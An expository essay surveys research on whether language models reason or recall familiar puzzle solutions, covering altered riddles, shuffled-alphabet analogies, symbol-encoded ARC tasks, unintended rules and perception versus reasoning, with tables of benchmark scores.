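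Fascendini and colleagues noticed that some riddles had more than one valid answer, and the scores above count the alternatives they accepted as correct. The models also did worse on the altered riddles when only one answer per riddle counted, so ambiguity probably affects the size of the gap more than whether there is one.

Another defense of the models is that nearly every text that looks like a riddle has a trick, so it makes sense to look for one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that this is still a response to how the question looks, whether one calls it pattern matching or rational inference. That seems to describe what happened correctly, but the defense does make the error more forgivable, since a habit that usually gives the right answer isn't foolish.

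### The same easy problem in a new setting

A model that fails on an altered puzzle might have solved the same problem if it had not looked familiar. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this by editing 97 famous logic and maths puzzles to make the answers obvious. They called the results "unpuzzles".

One famous puzzle starts with 100 closed lockers. The first person opens them all, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one, and so on up to the hundredth person. Ten lockers end up open. In the altered version, only the first two people take a turn, so 50 stay open, but a Gemini model still answered 10.

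Among the ten models tested on all 97 pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest drop, from 79% on the originals to 18% on the altered versions. OpenAI's o3, the newest of the group, released in April 2025, had the smallest, from 88% to 74%.

Another of the puzzles concerns 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, and so would their difference. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and changes of three can never bring any of them to zero, so the answer is no.

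The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so they can pair off with the 15 yellow ones and all turn maroon. Malek and colleagues then moved this easy problem to a new setting, in which 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans change their allegiance in the same way. They did the same for 64 altered puzzles. The table gives the percentage of these 64 that each model solved.

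| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| OpenAI o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All nine models scored higher in the new setting than on the altered puzzle, by an average of 11 points. If the easy problem had been too hard for them, changing the setting should not have helped.

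The size of this improvement is unreliable, though, because of how the researchers chose the puzzles. They told the people writing altered puzzles to keep only those that large models still got wrong. They kept a version in a new setting only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. Both rules increase the measured improvement, which for o3 is only about three puzzles out of 64.

The content of the mistakes is better evidence, since selection could make such mistakes more common but could not determine their content. A problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asks whether a woman called Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement. The first is more likely, because a combination can't be more probable than one of its parts. The altered version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks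 whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. OpenAI's o1 chose bank teller and explained the rule about combinations, although neither option was a combination. In 22 of the 97 altered puzzles, o1 answered wrongly by reproducing the original solution almost unchanged, and GPT-4o did so in 31.

Recall can also lead to a right answer. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it used the kind of argument that solves the original. It showed that the arithmetic did not rule out an all-maroon ending and concluded that one was possible, without mentioning that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. Marking only the final answers therefore underestimates how often a stored solution shapes the response.

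A model that fails on the chameleons but solves the football version can evidently do the reasoning that the easy problem needs, and recalling the famous puzzle interfered with it. Failure on an altered puzzle thus shows that a stored schema can determine a model's response, but not that the model can't reason when nothing triggers a schema. Success on the football version doesn't show much fluid reasoning either, since pairing off two equal groups is easy, and a model that can do it might never find the argument about steps of three by itself.

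### Suspected typos and longer reasoning

A model may also detect the change but treat it as a mistake. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found this in the written reasoning of several models. In Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits, the number of pairs grows each month. The researchers made the rabbits permanently infertile, so the number never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and went back to the usual sequence. A model also treated it as a typo when another prompt stated that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs.

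Someone who asks about permanently infertile rabbits may well have made a typo, and a helpful assistant might reasonably answer the question it thinks they meant. Jang and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by adding notes saying that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model should follow it as written. The model Qwen3-32B solved 30% of 34 altered competition problems without a note, and 36% to 43% with one, depending on which of three versions was used. It solved 73% of the original problems, so suspicion of typos seems to explain only part of the difference, although some of the altered problems may also have been harder.

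Extended reasoning can make a model worse at solving altered puzzles, even though it gives the model more chances to notice the change. Jang and colleagues tested several models with extended reasoning switched on and off, using 80 altered puzzles based on ten originals. Qwen3-32B solved 68% without extended reasoning and 37% with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got worse, from 73% to 53%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 66%. When the researchers cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short on the competition problems, it solved 51% of the altered ones instead of 30%, but only 29% of the originals instead of 73%. This model needed long reasoning for ordinary mathematics, but that reasoning apparently also gave it time to return to the familiar problem.

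Other results suggest the opposite. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models dating from October 2024 to May 2025 on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The leading models solved nearly all the originals. On the altered versions, human graders marked 60% of o3's answers correct, 58% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 30% of those from GPT-4o, which has no extended reasoning. o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o did not, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 did not.

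But o3 and GPT-4o differ in much more than the length of their reasoning, so switching reasoning on and off within one model is a better-controlled comparison. The results of doing this varied by model, so it is unclear whether extended reasoning would have helped the models that failed on the altered riddles to solve them.

Some of the altered puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL* also replace one trick with another. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The familiar answer is that the river is frozen, but the hot weather rules that out. The intended answer seems to be that the dog is bald. A model that misses this may have recalled the old answer or may have failed to solve the new riddle.

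### Mental set in language models

In all these experiments, the misleading habit comes from training. Luchins created the habit in his subjects during the experiment, and a few researchers have tried something similar with language models.

Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, used sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?. The long method is to add up the left side and subtract 7, and the short one is to cancel the sevens and add 5 and 9. The models first saw sums in which nothing cancels, which might have led them to use the long method on these too.

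The experiment gives little sign of mental set, the habit of reusing a familiar method when a simpler one would work. Seeing the other sums first mostly raised accuracy and didn't change the number of steps the models took. Haq and colleagues saw a sign of mental set in the longer solutions that models wrote when told to reason step by step. But the models wrote three steps whether or not they had seen the other sums, so the instruction more likely caused the extra length. The study had only six problems per condition and tested models from 2024, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1.

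The benchmark *MemTrapBench* (2026) has a design closer to the water-jar experiment. A model successfully applies one complicated strategy for 30 to 40 conversation turns, then gets a problem that looks similar but has a much simpler solution. This could produce a real mental set, but a long conversation may also make a model worse at all tasks. An equally long conversation about something else would be a good control.

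An older study, *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023), examined distraction within the puzzle itself. It used walls from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort 16 words into four related groups. The show's writers include words that seem to belong together but don't. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 solved at most 7 of 494 walls, whereas the contestants solved 285.

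The researchers then swapped groups between walls at random, which broke up most of the deliberate distractions, and GPT-4 solved up to 68. They interpret this as evidence of fixation, the tendency to stick with a misleading first idea. However, groups from different walls may also have less in common, which would make them easier for anyone to sort, and the researchers had no human results for the rearranged walls. The study is therefore consistent with mental set but does not test it very directly. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

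### Newer models

In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested models about as recent as the newest ones in the riddle study. One of their problems is a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the classic version, a contestant who wants the car hidden behind one of three doors chooses a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door without the car and offers the chance to switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two times out of three.

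In the variant, two doors hide sheep and the third hides a car. The contestant wants the special sheep, which the host can't tell from the ordinary one. The host opens a door with a sheep behind it, revealing the ordinary one. If the contestant's door hides the special sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host had only an even chance of doing so. The contestant's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the special sheep as the car, so the contestant should stay.

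Several models still recommended switching. The new story about sheep shares few details with the usual one, so a host and an offer to switch may be enough to trigger the schema. This is weaker evidence of recall than the puzzle about the cowboy's horse, because the variant is no easier than the original and "switch" was one of only three possible answers. A model could have chosen it by miscalculating the probabilities.

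The nearest evidence for the models of late 2026 comes from Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants, and tested 18 models, including Gemini 4 Carbon. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On average, these five had an 86% chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each.

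These models evidently make few mistakes on simple questions. The test can't show whether an altered riddle would still mislead them, because its questions were new and so had no famous answers to recall. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Gemini 3.1 Pro was already far ahead of the other models on altered riddles, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to current models.

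An experimenter could use the same method on a public ARC task, such as the one with the yellow cells, by altering the example pairs so that copies of the grid replace the black cells instead of the coloured ones. A model that still put the copies at the coloured cells would be answering the published task, much as models sometimes treat a new game as a familiar one. A correct answer would show that the model had followed the examples in placing the copies, though it might still have taken the idea of copying the grid from memory.

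## Keeping the rule and changing its appearance

The altered riddles and puzzles have different right answers from the originals. An experimenter can also keep a puzzle's rule and change only its appearance. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes the two methods as complementary. If an edit doesn't change a question's meaning, a model that reasons should still succeed, while one that has memorised the wording may fail.

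Changing a puzzle's appearance sometimes helps the solver, as it did when the chameleons were replaced with football fans, because the familiar version suggested the wrong answer. More often, the familiar appearance suggests the right answer, so a solver that relies on it should be less accurate when it changes.

### The same rule in a shuffled alphabet

Letter puzzles like those written for Copycat suit this method well. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what does *ijkl* change to? Most people replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet and answer *ijkm*. A language model's training data contains the alphabet in its usual order many times, and may contain this kind of puzzle too.

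Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, put the letters in a random order and showed solvers the result:

```
xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse
```

Suppose *xylk* changes to *xylw*. What does *tnjr* change to? In the reordered alphabet, *w* comes right after *k*, so the rule is still to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after *r* is *q*, so the answer is *tnjq*. A solver that reverts to the ordinary alphabet would answer *tnjs*. Researchers call unusual versions like this counterfactual tasks.

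### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

The models in this dispute are several generations old, but the arguments apply to any test of this type. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) gave GPT-3 and 57 students letter puzzles that used the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 solved more of them than the average student and tended to do worse on the same types as the students did. Webb and colleagues concluded that it had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them.

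Hodel and West objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles online. They tested it with the shuffled alphabet and also made the rules skip a letter, so that *xylk* became *xylb*. GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in four of the six types, while 121 students did about as well as on the originals. GPT-3 did much better at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, perhaps because these use only letters already in the string. Skipping a letter lowered its scores on most types even in the ordinary alphabet, so the shuffling can't account for the whole drop.

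*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) separated the two changes. Its simplest problems kept to single steps but reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or used an invented alphabet of symbols. Across all these alphabets, people solved 75% of the simplest problems, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People's accuracy stayed fairly level as the alphabet became less familiar, while the models' accuracy fell, most of all with symbols. The models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet, so they had apparently understood the instructions.

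Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To work out how *xylk* becomes *xylb*, a solver has to notice that *b* is two places after *k* in that alphabet. When two letters were at most two places apart in either direction, GPT-4 identified the distance between them only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing among those distances.

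GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the shuffled problems. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people. When the researchers told this version not to use code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code, not from another difference between the versions.

The preprint by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) shows how the code helped. In one problem, *qahv* changes to *qahm*, and the solver has to change *kwbf* in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a program that turned the first two strings into positions in the alphabet, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17. The last number had gone up by two, so GPT-4 answered *kwbt*, which is correct. It failed nine of ten problems that required adding a letter two places further on. In those nine, it treated the distance as a single step without measuring it with code. It measured the distance in the tenth and answered correctly.

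This is good evidence that counting caused many of the failures. That explanation fits the problems that skip a letter better than Lewis and Mitchell's simplest ones, which seem to require only the ability to name the next letter.

Sceptics can also object that the program turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one about numbers. Webb and colleagues agree, but point out that people also solve insight problems by representing them differently, and that GPT-4 chose the conversion itself. But looking up an item's position in a list is routine in programming, so GPT-4 may have applied a schema it already knew. The model evidently did more than recall similar letter puzzles, and the results were nearly the same with a second shuffled alphabet made for the study. This is evidence that it combined known steps, but not clear evidence that it formed a new representation.

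Some of the errors came from following a different valid rule, not from a failure of reasoning. In one problem, the rule is to sort the letters into the order of a shuffled alphabet, so *xklyw* becomes *xylkw* and *hrqaj* should become *jrqah*. But the first change also fits a rule of swapping the second and fourth letters, which would turn *hrqaj* into *haqrj*. In the preprint, 23 of the 50 errors that GPT-4 made with code followed an alternative valid rule like this.

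### Newer models on the same puzzles

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) gave the shuffled problems to five recent models. Each model tried 1,200 problems, half with single steps and half with double steps. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Model | Single steps | Double steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2 | 97.3 |
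| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

Four of the five models did better on the double-step problems than the people in Webb and colleagues' study, who solved 51.5% of them. The best models now have little trouble with a shuffled alphabet. The weaker scores are harder to interpret because Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the official answer, and other answers can follow a different valid rule. Qwen3.8-27B scored only 3% on repairing faulty double-step sequences, but in the earlier preprint all ten of GPT-4's errors on that type of problem followed another valid rule.

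The models were not tested on the ordinary alphabet, so these results don't show how much the shuffling reduced accuracy. The problems also come from a set that has been public for some time, so the shuffled alphabet itself may have become familiar.

### ARC grids in punctuation marks

Gemini 3 Deep Think's references to ARC's colours raised the question of how much a model's score depends on the grids being written in the usual way. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary test of this on GPT-5.2. The researchers replaced each digit with a symbol throughout every task and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

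```
0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9
!  ?  &  @  #  %  $  ^  ~  /
```

The input with the yellow cells would change like this:

```
4 0 0        # ! !
0 0 4        ! ! #
4 0 0        # ! !
```

GPT-5.2, at medium reasoning effort, attempted the public evaluation tasks of both ARC generations twice in each form. The table shows the percentage it solved.

| Tasks | Digits | Symbols | Difference in points |
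|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2 | 63.2 | 14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8 | 67.1 | 13.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5 | 16.8 | 5.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5 | 13.5 | 10.0 |

Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks has overfitted models such as GPT-5.2 to the digits, so scores obtained with digits overestimate how well the models would do on such puzzles in general. Scores dropped without digits in all four comparisons, though on ARC-AGI-2 the drop was only about seven tasks in one run and twelve in the other. GPT-5.2 also kept more than four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of its success on those tasks evidently didn't depend on seeing digits.

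Overfitting to ARC is only one possible cause of the drop in score. Digits have an order, so they allow unintended rules such as "fill the grid with the largest number", some of which happen to produce the right grid. Zero, unlike an exclamation mark, also suggests an empty cell, as black does to a person. Losing either advantage would lower a model's score even if it had never trained on ARC.

The symbols may also be harder for language models to read, because the models process text in chunks called tokens, and an unusual string can split into chunks that obscure its structure. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) reports that an early version of ChatGPT reasoned worse when relations had random letters as names than when they had simple labels such as "r1", and that it sometimes mistook the random letters for typing errors. People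 who build ARC solvers treat the encoding as a practical choice for similar reasons. Land compared nine ways of writing the grids, including symbols, before settling on digits separated by commas.

### Whether the model lost the rule or the ability to read it

Disguising a question can add work even when the designers regard the two versions as equivalent. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) reports average performance drops of 41% to 49% on four kinds of logically disguised question. In one example, the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 become Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, so a solver has to turn planets into numbers before looking for a pattern. Jupiter and Saturn are the fifth and sixth planets from the sun, so their positions don't match 6 and 8, and the pattern is lost unless the question supplies the intended code.

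An experimenter can check directly whether a model reads a puzzle correctly by asking it to copy the grid or locate a symbol. Lewis and Mitchell did something similar with number puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices. GPT-4 solved 81% of the originals, 79% when symbols replaced the digits, and 48% when the blank cell was somewhere other than the bottom right. It did worse with the blank moved even though it could correctly locate the blank in all nine positions of a simple test puzzle. People did no worse on either version. The symbols may have made little difference because the researchers left out the puzzles in which numbers rise or fall, so no remaining puzzle depended on a familiar order.

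A model that reads a grid correctly may still draw the answer incorrectly, and telling it the rule can test for this. Suppose GPT-5.2, when told the rules, had scored 95% on ARC-AGI-1 with digits and 78% with symbols. Dividing its unaided scores in the first run by these figures gives the chance of finding the rule, *u*, which is 0.81 in both cases. The symbols would then have made the rules harder to apply but no harder to find. If it had instead scored 95% in both encodings when told the rules, *u* would have fallen from 0.81 with digits to 0.67 with symbols. Beger and colleagues' preliminary test didn't include this condition, so it can't show whether the symbols made the rules harder to find or only harder to apply.

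Another control is to swap the digits that stand for colours, so that yellow is written as 7 and orange as 4, for example. The grids stay as easy to read but no longer match ARC's colour key. The same swap has to be applied to every grid in a task. *TraceViT* (2026) reports that 324 of the 500 ARC-AGI-2 tasks it examined have at least one colour with a fixed role in the rule, such as a grey axis. Recolouring only the test grid would break those tasks. Black is best left unchanged because solvers expect it to be background.

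Swapping only the labels can have a large effect on accuracy. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) describes a network that learns the meanings of invented words from examples. Its accuracy on the same rule depended on which word stood for which colour, and was lower in some cases when the network had to work out the word for yellow. No version was harder to read or took longer to execute, so this network's grasp of the rule seems tied to particular labels. The result concerns one specialised network, not large language models.

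*MemoReason* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for nine language models, using documents in which invented names replaced the real ones. All nine did worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacement, but only three did significantly worse when the answers stayed the same. The documents were equally strange in both cases, so difficulty reading them can't easily explain the difference. The two groups of questions may have differed in other ways, though.

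People should be tested on the same altered versions, because a fall in a model's score is weak evidence that it relied on memorized answers if people's scores fall too. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), people correctly predicted a program's output 40% of the time when it was written normally and 31% of the time when its names and structure were disguised. The programs did the same thing, and the lower score doesn't show that participants had memorized the answers. Lewis and Mitchell's participants also did much worse with symbols once the letter puzzles required a further step of abstraction.

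Researchers need to test people rather than guess how they will do. Webb expected people to find Hodel and West's problems much harder than the originals, but the students did not. Webb and colleagues' participants later did worse with double steps than with single ones, so the result also depends on who takes the test.

People see ARC puzzles as coloured squares, so the fair human version of the symbol test uses a different set of colours rather than a page of punctuation marks.

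### One rule at many sizes

Some researchers keep the rule and the encoding but vary how much work the rule requires. *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DRE-Bench, a set of 36 ARC-like tasks on four levels. The levels run from simple attributes such as size, through spatial changes and multi-step sequences, to physical ideas such as gravity. For each task, one program generates new inputs and another computes the answers. For example, a solver may have to move an object anywhere from 1 to 30 cells, or sort more and more items.

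Accuracy fell from level to level in the 11 models tested, which included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and all of them failed at the physical ideas. Yang and colleagues argue that a model has mastered a task's rule only if it keeps performing well as the task grows. Success at every size would be good evidence of mastery, but failure at large sizes is weak evidence that a model hasn't learned the rule, because a larger grid allows more chances for error. A model that knows the rule and draws each cell correctly 99.9% of the time would get 90% of 10×10 grids entirely right, but only 41% of 30×30 grids.

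Testing a rule repeatedly without making it harder avoids part of this problem. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate 1,600 ARC-like tasks, each with ten test grids. The best open model, Qwen3.5-27B, drew 63% of the grids correctly on average, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks.

If a model either had a rule or lacked it, and never slipped, the two percentages would be equal. If its success on each grid were independent of its success on the others, it would complete only about 1% of the tasks. The real result is in between, and small slips could explain much of the gap, since a model that had every rule but drew only nine grids in ten correctly would complete 35% of the tasks. Mondorf and colleagues also found that tasks with the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, had similar representations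 inside the models even when the tasks looked quite different. The models seem to represent something about the rule that doesn't depend on appearance, but this doesn't establish that they use it to draw the answer.

In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues ran a related test on GPT-5.4, using 20 public ARC tasks. The model had already passed each task in five ways, including writing the rule as a program and judging whether new examples followed it. With ten new sets of examples per task, it failed at least once on 15 of the 20. Some of these failures may be chance, since the model's answers vary even when the question is the same. But its programs still passed when the researchers ran them on up to 10,000 further grids. GPT-5.4 could therefore write a working rule and still give answers that contradicted it.

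## Right answers and the rules behind them

A model can have the right rule and still draw the wrong grid, as GPT-5.4 did, or have the wrong rule and draw the right grid. Cognitive scientists describe such cases using the distinction between performance and competence, which Noam Chomsky made in 1965. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without competence, while one who knows the material but panics performs badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models look almost exclusively for the first kind of case and overlook the second.

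An ARC score measures performance. It is supposed to indicate a competence, the ability to find the kind of rule the designer had in mind, but a correct grid is only indirect evidence of that ability.

### Many rules fit the same examples

In one puzzle from ConceptARC, a collection of easy ARC-like tasks, the input is a row of coloured cells and the output is a single cell. A person described the rule as taking the colour in the middle. The rule from Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, was to find the colour values that appear least often, sort them by size and take the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This rule fits all the examples and gives the right answer to the test.

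Three made-up rows show how that can happen:

```
row            middle colour    second-smallest of the rarest

3 3 8 5 5      8                8
1 4 7          4                4
4 1 7          1                4
```

Only a row like the bottom one would separate the two rules.

No reasonable number of examples narrows the choice to a single rule. A row of three cells can be coloured in 1,000 ways using ten colours, and a rule could assign any of the ten colours to each of those rows, so there are 10^1000 possible rules. Three examples settle the answer for three rows and leave 10^997 rules that fit perfectly. Nearly all of these are absurd, but the examples can't rule them out, so the solver has to prefer some rules to others before it starts.

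ARC's designers assume that a solver will prefer a simple combination of core-knowledge notions. *ARCANA* explicitly states that when several rules fit, the correct one is the one humans find most natural and least mentally demanding. The correct answers therefore depend partly on how people think.

Extra examples help in practice. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, built a small network that treats ARC as turning one picture into another. When Mondorf and colleagues trained this network from scratch on three examples of each of their 1,600 tasks, it drew 17.6% of the test grids correctly. With 24 examples per task, it drew 77.4% correctly. Networks generally learn better from more data, so some of this gain may not come from ruling out wrong rules. But Mondorf and colleagues suspect that with three examples the network often learned a partial rule or a shortcut.

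### The rules that people and models wrote down

Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell introduced ConceptARC in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), partly because they thought the original ARC might be too hard to be useful. ConceptARC covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles, and each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 test grids.

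Beger and colleagues used these tasks to examine the rules behind models' answers, in the same paper as the symbol test on GPT-5.2 (first published in October 2025 and revised in 2026). They asked three reasoning models for the output grid and a sentence or two stating the rule. The models saw each task as digits or as an image, with or without Python, and had one attempt. For comparison, the researchers had grids and rules from people who had done the same tasks online for the 2023 study, always as images.

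The table gives the percentage of grids each solver got right, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

On text, o3 did slightly better than people. Claude scored 60.2%, but it often drew the right grid with brackets or commas that the instructions did not allow. Counting those grids as correct would raise its score to 72.5%.

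The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into intended, unintended and incorrect ones, counting a rule as incorrect if it did not fit the examples. In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples, so it counted as unintended, even though it produced a wrong grid. o3's rule was to delete all the smallest objects, which does not fit the examples, so it counted as incorrect.

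One member of the team classified each rule, another reviewed the classification, and the team discussed doubtful cases. As a check, four members independently classified the same 192 rules. Pairs of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and would be 1 if they always agreed, was 0.70. This level of agreement is respectable for a judgement of this kind, but the boundary between intended and unintended rules is evidently not sharp.

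When o3 received the puzzles as text and could use Python, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Without Python, o3 had its best score, 77.1%, but 32% of its correct grids came with such a rule.

Many of the unintended rules used the numerical value of the digits that stand for colours. Others replaced a spatial idea with a statistic. In a task about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom one as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, which works when the shapes above hide much of it. Such substitutes were most common for stacked shapes, where they made up 71% of the rules that fitted the examples, compared with an average of 30% across all concepts. People's rules more often mentioned objects, shapes and lines, while the models' rules referred to cells,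 rows and values.

The published percentages suggest that o3, working with text and Python, stated about 137 unintended rules and gave a correct grid with 76 of them. Checking one grid therefore caught a little under half of the unintended rules. When o3 stated the intended rule, its grid was right 96% of the time.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

The researchers could not classify the rules behind 19% of people's correct grids, because the rules were missing or too unclear. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%, close to o3's. That is very unlikely, since 91% of the rules that could be classified were intended, which puts the human figure at 9% when the unclassified ones are left out. The 2023 study collected no rules for people's wrong grids, so nobody can make the same comparison for those.

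The difference in format is a more serious problem. People saw coloured squares, so they could not have used the size of a digit. Nobody has tested whether people who read the digits would use similar shortcuts. In o3's two runs with images and no Python, only 4 of its 59 correct grids came with an unintended rule, compared with about a fifth of its correct grids on text. The digits may well be part of the reason o3 gave unintended rules. But these 59 grids probably came from the easiest tasks, and another 14 of them came with a rule that was wrong.

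Beger and colleagues reply that they are challenging an inference others had drawn from scores on this same text format, that models reason with humanlike abstractions. The models' own rules undermine that inference whatever people would do with digits. This reply seems right, but it also means that the gap between 27% and 7% does not cleanly measure how differently people and models think.

### Why the score errs in both directions

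The next table compares how often each model drew the right grid with how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not the grid was right. The figures are percentages of the 480 tasks with Python allowed. The intended-rule figures for text combine the published percentages.

| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
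| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |

On text, o3's score is 18 points higher than the rate at which it found the intended rule, and with images it is 11 points lower. The gaps arise because a score depends on both finding a rule and applying it, which can be separated by giving solvers the rule as a hint. On text, a model applies rules easily and can also get right answers using rules nobody intended. With images, it may find the rule but then misjudge the size of the grid or put an object one cell too far to the left.

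Claude and o3 stated the intended rule equally often on text, although o3 scored 20 points higher. Someone who compared only their scores would wrongly conclude that o3 was much better at finding the designers' rules.

Images also made the rules harder to find. When o3 was given images instead of text, its accuracy fell by 46 points and its rate of finding the intended rule fell by 17 points. So misreading the picture probably explains much of the drop in accuracy, but some of the drop came earlier, when the model was looking for the rule.

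### Perception as the bottleneck

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to measure how much of models' failure on visual puzzles comes from misreading the images. They had a model describe each image in words, one at a time so that it could not compare them, and then solve the puzzle with the descriptions available. On Mini-ARC, a set of ARC-like tasks with small grids, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20%. Scores on two other kinds of visual puzzle rose by 11 and 12.5 points.

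In one of these, the solver works out which objects activate a board. The weak model LLaVA-1.5 solved 34.5% of these problems with its own descriptions and 82.5% with descriptions by GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 93% when it did the whole task itself, so better descriptions closed most of the gap between the two models. Wang and colleagues also read the models' explanations and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception.

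That last figure probably overestimates what better perception would fix. The researchers attributed each failure to the earliest mistake, so if a model misread a grid but would have missed the rule anyway, they counted it as a failure of perception. GPT-4o still failed four fifths of the Mini-ARC tasks when given the descriptions, although many of the descriptions were wrong.

It is also hard to separate perception from reasoning. In the ARC task where short red lines serve as axes of symmetry, a solver can describe them as "lines" without making a visual error, but a solver who describes them as "mirrors" has nearly solved the puzzle. Researchers who study insight treat this kind of redescription as the difficult part of the problem. Producing a good description can therefore involve some of the reasoning, even if each description covers only one image.

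*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) proposes a more even-handed test. The experimenter gives a model better visual information and leaves the reasoning to it, then helps with the reasoning and leaves the perception to it, and counts the failures that each kind of help fixes. The result describes one model on one set of problems, and doesn't establish that the problems themselves are about perception or reasoning.

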